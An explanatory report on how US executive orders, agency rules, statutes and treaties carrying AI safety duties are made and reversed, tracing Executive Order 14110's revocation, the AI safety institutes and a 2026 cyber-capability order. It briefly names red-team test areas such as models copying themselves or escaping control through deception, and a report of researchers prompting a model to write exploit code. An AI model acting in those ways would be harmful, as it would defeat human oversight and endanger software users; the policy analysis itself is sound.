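# Executive orders, statutes and treaties as vehicles for AI safety rules: how easily each is reversed and what each costs

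## How executive orders, statutes and treaties are made and undone

A government that wants to require AI developers to test their models before release, or to report serious accidents, has to put that duty into a legal form. In the United States, the president can sign an executive order, which is a written directive to federal agencies. An agency can issue a rule, which is a binding regulation made under powers Congress has given it. Congress can pass a statute. The country can also take on a duty to other countries, either through a treaty, which two-thirds of the senators present must approve, or through an executive agreement, which the president concludes without that vote.

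Any of these instruments could impose the same duty in nearly the same words. They differ in who must agree to create the duty and who must agree to end it. A person or body whose agreement the law requires is a *veto point*, and the table lists the veto points for each instrument in US federal law. The table omits courts, which can strike down an order, rule or statute that lacks a legal basis, no matter who supports it.

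| Instrument | Who must agree to make it | Who must agree to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | The president, or Congress by statute |
| Agency rule | The agency, after public notice, comment and a reasoned explanation | The agency, normally by the same procedure, or Congress |
| Statute | Both houses (with 60 senators to end debate) and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The same |
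| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice, often the president alone |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with a statute | Usually the president |

### Executive orders

A president makes an executive order by signing it, usually after a draft has gone to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates the agencies, and then to the Justice Department, whose lawyers check its legality. President Kennedy set out this procedure in a 1962 order. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report for the research arm of Congress, notes that presidents have issued significant orders without following it and that the 1962 order sets no penalty for doing so. Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, discusses archival research by Andrew Rudalevige, who found that agencies often bargain at length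 over an order's content. Rudalevige also has preliminary evidence that longer deliberation makes orders last longer.

An executive order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running through a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it.

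Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. Where Congress has been silent, the president is in a "zone of twilight" and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. A president who acts against the will of Congress can rely only on presidential powers under the Constitution that Congress cannot limit.

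An executive order cannot give a domestic regulator powers that no statute gives it. The president can tell an agency which of its existing powers to use, and when. In April 2020, for instance, President Trump directed the agriculture secretary to keep meat and poultry plants operating. He cited the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritise contracts and allocate materials for national defence. To stop companies from releasing untested AI models, a president would likewise need an existing law that lets some agency forbid the release. An order also cannot draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

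Judges still enforce the requirement. Washburn University School of Law's *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) lists *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency-powers statute. Judges do not always agree on the limits of a delegated power. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. He held that the fee was a tax and that Congress had never delegated the power to levy it. Another federal court had earlier upheld the same fee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

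An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it immediately without consulting anyone. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. President Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, President George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and President Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

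Congress can cancel an executive order that rests on delegated power, but only by passing a statute, which a president who likes the order can veto. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. It is sometimes easier for Congress to refuse to fund what an order requires. For years, its spending laws banned funding for a legal unit that President Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943.

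*Reversing Executive Action* (Shtrakman, 2017) describes attempts to undo one order through Congress, the courts and a later president. In November 2001 President George W. Bush gave former presidents wider power to keep their official papers closed. A bill to repeal the order passed the House in 2007 by 333 votes to 93, more than enough to override a veto there, but stalled in the Senate, reportedly because one senator placed a hold on it. Historians sued and, after years of litigation, won an injunction against one section. President Obama revoked the whole order on his first full day in office.

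### Agency rules

An agency can issue a binding rule only under authority that Congress has delegated to it (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets the procedure, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in three steps in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). First, the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule. Second, it takes written comments from the public, and must consider and answer the significant ones. Third, it publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Most rules cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*).

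The Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. Anyone who believes the agency has violated the process can ask a court to review its action, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. Judges can also reject a repeal as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency cannot give adequate reasons for it.

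A rule can stay in force after the president revokes the order that prompted it. The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act and can revoke an order without notice or comment. But the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) concludes that agencies will likely have to use notice and comment whenever they create, amend or repeal a rule at the president's direction. When President Obama revoked two of his predecessor's orders on regulation in 2009, the rules and guidelines that had put those orders into practice remained in place, so he also instructed agencies to rescind them.

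A recent dispute over air pollution shows how long a rule can stay in force under an administration that opposes it. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden tightened the national limits on soot. After the change of president, the agency told the federal appeals court in Washington that it meant to replace the limits and asked the judges to throw them out, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*. That would have spared the agency from defending the limits while it wrote new ones. *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid To Deregulate Deadly Soot Pollution* (Daly, 2026) reported that the court unanimously refused in June 2026. The 2024 limits stayed in place for the time being.

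The protection covers only finished rules. Presidents Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all moved within days of taking office to halt rules that their predecessors had not completed. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* also describes a faster way to undo recently completed rules, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the president signs it. The law then treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute authorises it.

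Guidance has almost no protection against reversal. An agency need not take public comments when it only explains how it interprets a law or regulation, or when it changes that interpretation. The Labor Department wrote in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay, wrote in 2006 that they were not, and returned to its first view in 2010, all without public comment. The Supreme Court held in *Perez* that the 2010 reversal did not require any. An AI testing standard that an agency publishes as guidance is therefore about as easy to withdraw as an executive order.

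The APA also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In 2025 President Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful more quickly. Nachmany, in *"Good Cause" to Deregulate*, welcomed the instruction as a quick way to bring agencies back within the limits Congress had set. Jack Jones and Max Sarinsky, in a brief cited by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, argue that the administration is misusing the exception. Skipping notice and comment is also risky when agencies make new rules. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for several states that had challenged a Biden-era regulation on cooking appliances, which the Energy Department had issued without notice and comment (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

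### Statutes

A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Senate rules also let a minority prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Certain budget bills are exempt. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can enact it only by a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

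Repealing a statute takes another statute, which must also pass both houses and be signed by the president or survive a veto. People who want to keep a law therefore need to block its repeal at only one of these steps. A majority in either house can do this, and so can 41 senators who refuse to end debate. A president who wants to keep the law can veto the repeal, and needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain the veto. The same rules make a law equally hard to pass in the first place, since 41 senators can block an AI safety statute as well as its repeal.

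Congress can make an executive order harder to reverse by writing its terms into law. It did so with several orders that imposed sanctions on Russia. A president could previously lift those sanctions with a new order, but must now follow the statute's procedure and meet its conditions.

Courts can also undo a statute without a vote in Congress. Congress passed the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel individual provisions of a bill, and President Clinton signed and used it. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 because the Constitution did not allow Congress to give the president that power.

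### Treaties and executive agreements

The president's representatives negotiate a treaty, and the president sends it to the Senate. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve it before the president can ratify it. If all 100 attend, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. No other instrument in the table needs so large a share of the Senate from the outset. The House has no vote on the treaty itself.

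The Constitution has no clause on leaving treaties, but most modern treaties have a *withdrawal clause* that sets out how a party can leave and how much notice it must give. Presidents have often given that notice without asking the Senate, though lawyers still dispute whether this is legal. As long as the practice stands, a president needs the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but can withdraw without them. A president who dislikes a statute must persuade Congress to repeal it, so a treaty can be harder for the United States to make than a statute and much easier to end.

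The duties that come with a treaty can remain after the United States leaves it, because many treaties have no direct force in American courts and take effect there through statutes. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges could not enforce the United Nations Charter's promise to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice without a statute, and that a presidential memorandum could not make it enforceable. A treaty on AI testing might likewise bind the United States towards other governments but place no duty on any company until Congress passed a statute. That statute would normally stay in force after a president had left the treaty.

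Executive agreements don't need the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require, and presidents conclude far more of them. Some rest on an ordinary statute passed by both houses, as trade agreements usually do. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. A president can usually withdraw by giving any notice the text requires. A successor can therefore undo an agreement that rests on presidential authority alone about as easily as an executive order, apart from the notice period.

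### Parliamentary systems

The American numbers reflect a system in which rival parties can hold the presidency, the House and the Senate at the same time. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, a government holds office because it commands a majority in the elected chamber, so it normally has the votes to pass its bills. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. A single election can therefore give a new government the votes to repeal its predecessor's laws. A British government with a thin majority may still have to bargain with its own MPs, and in other countries coalition partners, strong upper houses and constitutional courts create further obstacles to changing the law.

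### Formal and practical durability

*Formal durability* is how long a legal text stays in force. *Practical durability* is how long the duties, offices and habits it created last, whether or not the text is still in force.

The Mexico City policy on foreign aid illustrates both. The Reagan administration announced it in 1984. Foreign organisations that wanted American family-planning money had to certify that they would not perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with funds from other sources. Clinton rescinded the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump restored and widened it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021 and Trump restored it again in January 2025. It has been in effect for 23 of the past 42 years, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated February 2026), an explainer by the health-policy organisation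 KFF. Presidents made nearly all of these changes by memorandum, which has the same legal authority as an executive order. Congress imposed a version by statute only once, for one year, and every other bill to impose or overturn the policy failed.

Whether the policy is in force has thus depended on which party holds the White House. Its practical effects are harder to trace. A federal audit found 54 instances during the first Trump administration in which organisations declined the terms, giving up $153 million in funding. Studies from periods when the policy was in effect report gaps in services, lost partnerships between organisations, and groups that restricted themselves more than the terms required. Biden's memorandum removed the condition, but it could not by itself restore closed services or broken partnerships. Because the studies cover years when the policy was in force, they cannot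 show how long such gaps lasted after it was lifted.

In January 2026 the second Trump administration put the policy into three agency rules that cover most non-military foreign aid. A successor who wants to end the policy will have to repeal those rules as well as revoke a memorandum. The extra step may add little delay, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on foreign affairs and grants from notice and comment.

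An order, statute or treaty can also have less practical effect than intended while it is still in force. In his first week in office, President Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about the order in July 2024.

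## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its revocation in January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. President Trump, who had campaigned against the order, revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. By then agencies had written guidance, surveyed AI companies, appointed new officials and begun work on binding rules. Some of this work ended with the order, and some continued under Trump.

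### What the order required

Most of the order instructed federal agencies. Section 4.2 was the part that reached private companies, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), can do many kinds of task, and performs well at some that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

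Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from attack. They also had to report who held the trained model's weights (its parameters) and how they kept them secure, and to share the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Until the government published its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether the model could copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests or give Commerce the power to stop a release.

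A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order added a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which companies had to report. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster separately had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a set of machines in a single data centre, with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that maximum would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs don't reach the theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

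The figure of 10^26 was therefore a placeholder, which Commerce was supposed to revise regularly. It was also high. In September 2024 the department judged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below it, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. State legislators later copied the number into their own laws, so it remains in use even though the order was revoked.

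The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud-computing companies. The rules would require these companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

The order assigned tasks to several agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, had 270 days to produce guidelines on safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Office of Management and Budget was to instruct agencies on their own use of AI. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and Biden only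 encouraged them to consider similar steps.

### The Defense Production Act and the objections

Congress had passed no law on reporting by AI developers, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the Act lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts, while Title VII lets the government gather information. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), by the University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein, points out that Biden used only Title VII.

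Commerce explained its legal reasoning when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where it is needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 executive order had already passed these powers to Commerce. The department argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were coming to depend on AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. It said the government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, how well companies protected them from theft and sabotage, and which of their abilities an enemy might exploit.

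Republicans in Congress objected within weeks. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that at a December 2023 hearing, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent because he had not also used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds denied that AI was a national emergency. The fullest criticism came at a House hearing in March 2024, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, said that the Act existed to secure critical goods in wartime or an emergency. She argued that the new powers had no natural end because AI was not going away.

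Mace also cited a letter to Commerce from the attorneys general of 20 states. They argued that the Act allows the government to promote and prioritise production, but that Biden was using it to act as a gatekeeper for a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told the committee that the order turned a law for encouraging production into one for restricting it.

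The emergency objection is the weaker of the two because the information-gathering clause that Commerce relied on does not mention an emergency. The separate provisions on cloud computing did rest on one, which President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The attorneys general raised a harder problem, because although a survey of an industry's capacity fits the Act comfortably, an indefinite series of quarterly reports on safety tests is further from its text. Commerce answered that defence contractors cannot use unreliable models. That is true, but it is also true of most products the military buys, so the same reasoning could support safety reporting in many other industries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* treated the question as open soon after Biden signed the order, and no court appears to have settled it before the revocation.

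Critics were much less hostile to the rest of the order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also testified at the March hearing. In *Chilson Testimony* (2024), he accepted that the president could order agencies to gather information and apply their existing powers. He thought the order was best justified where it dealt with the government's own use of AI. Mace also welcomed its provisions on hiring AI staff and buying AI services. The senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, defended the whole order and quoted witnesses chosen by the Republicans for an earlier hearing, who had called it an important first step and asked Congress to take the next one. A statute could have removed the legal doubt, but Congress did not pass one before Biden left office.

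### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, reprinted for Congress as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is the 59th item on its list of cancelled Biden orders and memoranda, which number 78 according to a later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Executive Order 14148 opens with a general attack on Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate, and gives no reason that concerns AI. It also instructed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

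Congress had no part in this decision. In March 2025 Trump sent the Speaker of the House a short letter reporting the revocation under two laws on emergency powers, because Biden's order had amended the 2015 order on malicious cyber activity. He added that the national emergency declared in 2015 was still in effect.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its text already refers to Biden's order as revoked (Federal Register, 2025). The new order deals with the policies and rules that agencies had made under Biden's order, which the revocation had left in place. Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to review all of them immediately and identify any that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's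 global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.

If a measure would take time to remove, the order required agencies to grant every exemption that the existing rules permitted until the removal was complete. It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on AI and White House officials 180 days to write an AI action plan.

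The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) gave the administration's reasons for the revocation. It called Biden's order "dangerous" and said its requirements were "unnecessarily burdensome", gave the government too much control over how companies developed AI, and would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It also said that American AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that Trump was keeping a promise to revoke the order. The fact sheet attributes the revocation to the order of 23 January, but the US Code notes reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* attribute it to the order of 20 January.

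Neither the fact sheet nor the order names a particular requirement as too costly. Commerce had estimated that its permanent reporting rule would take the affected companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, which is little for businesses able to afford such models. That estimate left out the risk of handing over trade secrets. Mace had warned at the 2024 hearing that having to hand them over might drive developers abroad, and that the collected data could become a list of targets for foreign spies. The complaint about ideological bias applies less to the reporting duty than to other parts of Biden's order, such as its commitment to advance equity and civil rights through AI policy.

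The fact sheet also listed Trump's own executive actions on AI from 2019 and 2020, which were based on orders that Biden had left in force. New presidents have little reason to revoke a predecessor's order when they share its aims.

### What happened to the work done under the order

Biden's order set dozens of tasks. The effect of the January 2025 revocation on each task depended largely on how far the task had progressed by then and whether it bound anyone outside government.

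| Product of the order | Status on 20 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI developers | Sent in January 2024 | Commerce had already collected the answers |
| Quarterly reporting rule for developers and cluster owners | Proposed in September 2024 | Never made final |
| Rule on foreign customers of cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024 | Not final when Biden left office |
| Budget office memo M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | In force | Replaced by M-25-21 in April 2025 |
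| Budget office memo M-24-18, on buying AI | In force | Replaced by M-25-22 in April 2025 |
| NIST companion guide on generative AI | Published in July 2024 | Remained available as voluntary guidance |
| Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in finance | Published in March 2024 | Complete, with nothing left to revoke |

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey, without first issuing a rule, to companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The rule it proposed on 11 September 2024 would have made such reporting a regular duty. Each quarter, a company would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about security, model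 weights and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The proposal also raised the provisional network-speed threshold for a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey.

The bureau took more than ten months to publish this proposal. The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, leaving just over three months to answer the comments and issue a final rule before the change of president. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in November. Commerce never completed it, so the new administration did not have to repeal a rule to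 prevent the quarterly reports from starting.

The cloud rule was unfinished too, but its identity checks also built on an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The revocations of January 2025 did not include that order.

The budget office's first memo, M-24-10, required each agency to have a chief AI officer, and the larger ones to have a board overseeing their use of AI. It also set minimum safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The second memo, M-24-18, covered AI purchasing. The budget office replaced both on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline.

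The new memos changed less than the wording of the revocation suggested. They kept the chief AI officers and the governance boards. They merged rights-affecting and safety-affecting systems into one category, called "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and keep them under human oversight. The memos dropped a separate requirement to assess a system's effect on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

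There are two likely reasons so much of the content lasted. Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 that required the budget office to guide agencies on their use of AI, so the administration could rewrite the guidance but not abandon it. This part of Biden's order also had support among his critics, as Chilson's testimony and Mace's remarks show. The memos were as easy to withdraw as the order itself, but the practices they set up continued because the next administration also wanted most of them.

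NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. The order cited the framework as existing work and asked only for additions to it, so the revocation left the framework untouched. The generative AI guide that NIST wrote because of the order also remained. Both documents are voluntary, which gave the Trump administration less reason to remove them. Its July 2025 action plan recommended revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

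By the time Trump revoked the order in January 2025, agencies had completed reports, risk assessments and pilot projects that no later president could undo. The revocation could only end requirements to repeat them, such as the rule that agencies with authority over critical infrastructure, including power and water, assess the risks of AI at least once a year. The existing assessments and the developers' answers to the January 2024 survey describe the AI systems of 2024 and become less useful as the technology changes.

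### If the reporting rule had been final

If Commerce had finished its proposed rule, the rule would have remained legally in force on 21 January 2025. The proposal cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, the 2012 order that delegated powers under it, and Biden's AI order. Trump revoked only Biden's AI order. To remove the rule, Commerce would normally have had to go through notice and comment again.

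The duty to report might still have ended within weeks. Trump's order of 23 January told agencies to grant exemptions from rules while they worked on repealing them. The reporting rule would also have been easy to neglect, because companies would have had to give details about their models only after the bureau sent them questions, and officials who did not want the information could have stopped sending them.

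The treatment of another Biden rule by the same bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, suggests that this would have happened. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which expanded export controls on advanced chips and AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has considered public comments. On 13 May, two days before companies were due to start complying, the bureau announced that it intended to rescind the rule, and the responsible under secretary told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In the announcement, the bureau called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

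The formal repeal has taken far longer, but the delay has done almost nothing to preserve the Diffusion Rule in practice. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the government's list of planned regulations still included rescinding the rule in 2026. The administration drafted a replacement and withdrew it in March 2026. A former official told Freifeld (2026), a Reuters reporter, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine global AI dominance with national security.

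A reporting rule would still have had some value to its supporters even if officials declined to enforce it. Companies would still have had a legal duty to report, backed by the criminal penalties in the Defense Production Act, and some might have kept reporting to be safe. A later administration could have resumed enforcing the rule without taking another year to write a new one.

But a final rule would have faced risks that the unfinished one avoided. Companies or states could have sued and won a ruling that the Act does not cover safety reports. Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which would have barred Commerce from reissuing it. Any final version would have come late enough in Biden's term to qualify, and Republicans controlled both houses from January 2025. The Act behind the rule is also temporary. Congress has extended it many times, and when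 Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran through September of that year.

Trump's revocation of the order left the president's powers under the Defense Production Act in place. In February 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which would be far more coercive than the reporting duty that Republicans had called overreach. Rozenshtein also noted that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law did not cover AI at all. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a future president could use it to demand the same reports as Biden, and would face the same legal objections.

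### Biden's other orders on AI

Biden signed two more orders dealing with AI in his last week in office, and neither was among the 78 items that Trump revoked on 20 January. Executive Order 14141, of 14 January 2025, directed agencies to make federal land available for AI data centres and the power plants to supply them. Executive Order 14144, of 16 January, concerned cybersecurity and included a programme to use AI to defend computer networks. The list includes another order that Biden signed on 16 January, so their late date does not explain the omission.

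In June 2025 Trump amended the cybersecurity order, removing several of its requirements but keeping a narrower section on AI. That section required agencies to share data for research on cyber defence and to track security flaws in AI software. In July he revoked the data-centre order and replaced it with one on faster permits for such projects. The new order dropped Biden's conditions on clean energy but kept the plan to build on federal land.

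## AI safety institutes and model testing without a statute

On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his AI order, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Its staff would test advanced AI models and write guidance on measuring their risks. Congress had passed no law creating the institute, and Biden's order did not name it. Revoking the order in January 2025 therefore did not close the institute, but the Commerce Department could still close it, rename it or give it other work.

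### How the American and British institutes changed

The institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers.

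In 2024 the institute said its mission was to advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety, and it listed risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission, in a statement that did not mention individual rights. The center would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. It would also oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered an unnecessary burden on American companies.

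*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the testing agreements carried over from the institute to the center, and that by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI were also giving the government early access to their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) likewise traces the center's testing to the Biden administration. The center had a narrower mission than the institute but worked with more developers. The parts that lasted were those that the new administration wanted and the companies were willing to continue.

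The British institute went through a similar change a few months earlier. A Conservative government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also without a statute, within the science and technology department. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on the use of AI in weapons development, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

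Kyle made this change seven months into his party's term, so a mandate not set by statute can change without an election. Testing again continued after the change. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the British institute's tests of unreleased models as voluntary, but says the government's role in them is more institutionalised than in the United States.

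### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The Trump administration drafted an order on such models and planned a signing ceremony for May. Under the draft, according to Politico, the government would have asked developers for access to certain models up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing at the last minute, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the decision to reported objections from technology executives. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the draft and the order.

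Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) contrasts this with leaving the decision to a civilian body such as NIST, which has only a consulting role.

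The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model under development was covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government could also choose those partners together.

The 2023 order required companies to report test results to the government, including results on biological weapons. Under the 2026 order, the government requests access to the model itself, but companies don't have to grant it, and the order covers only cyber abilities. Levi and colleagues see the order as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023.

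Breaking Defense (2026) explains that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. The agency may benchmark any model without telling the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new AI models. But another clause preserves any powers that agencies already have by law, and within ten days the Commerce Department had used one of them to take a model off the market.

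### The government's interventions in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department suspending access to both models by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

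The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified a recall. The company later said its own testing showed that less capable models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, said that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handled assessments and cited CAISI.

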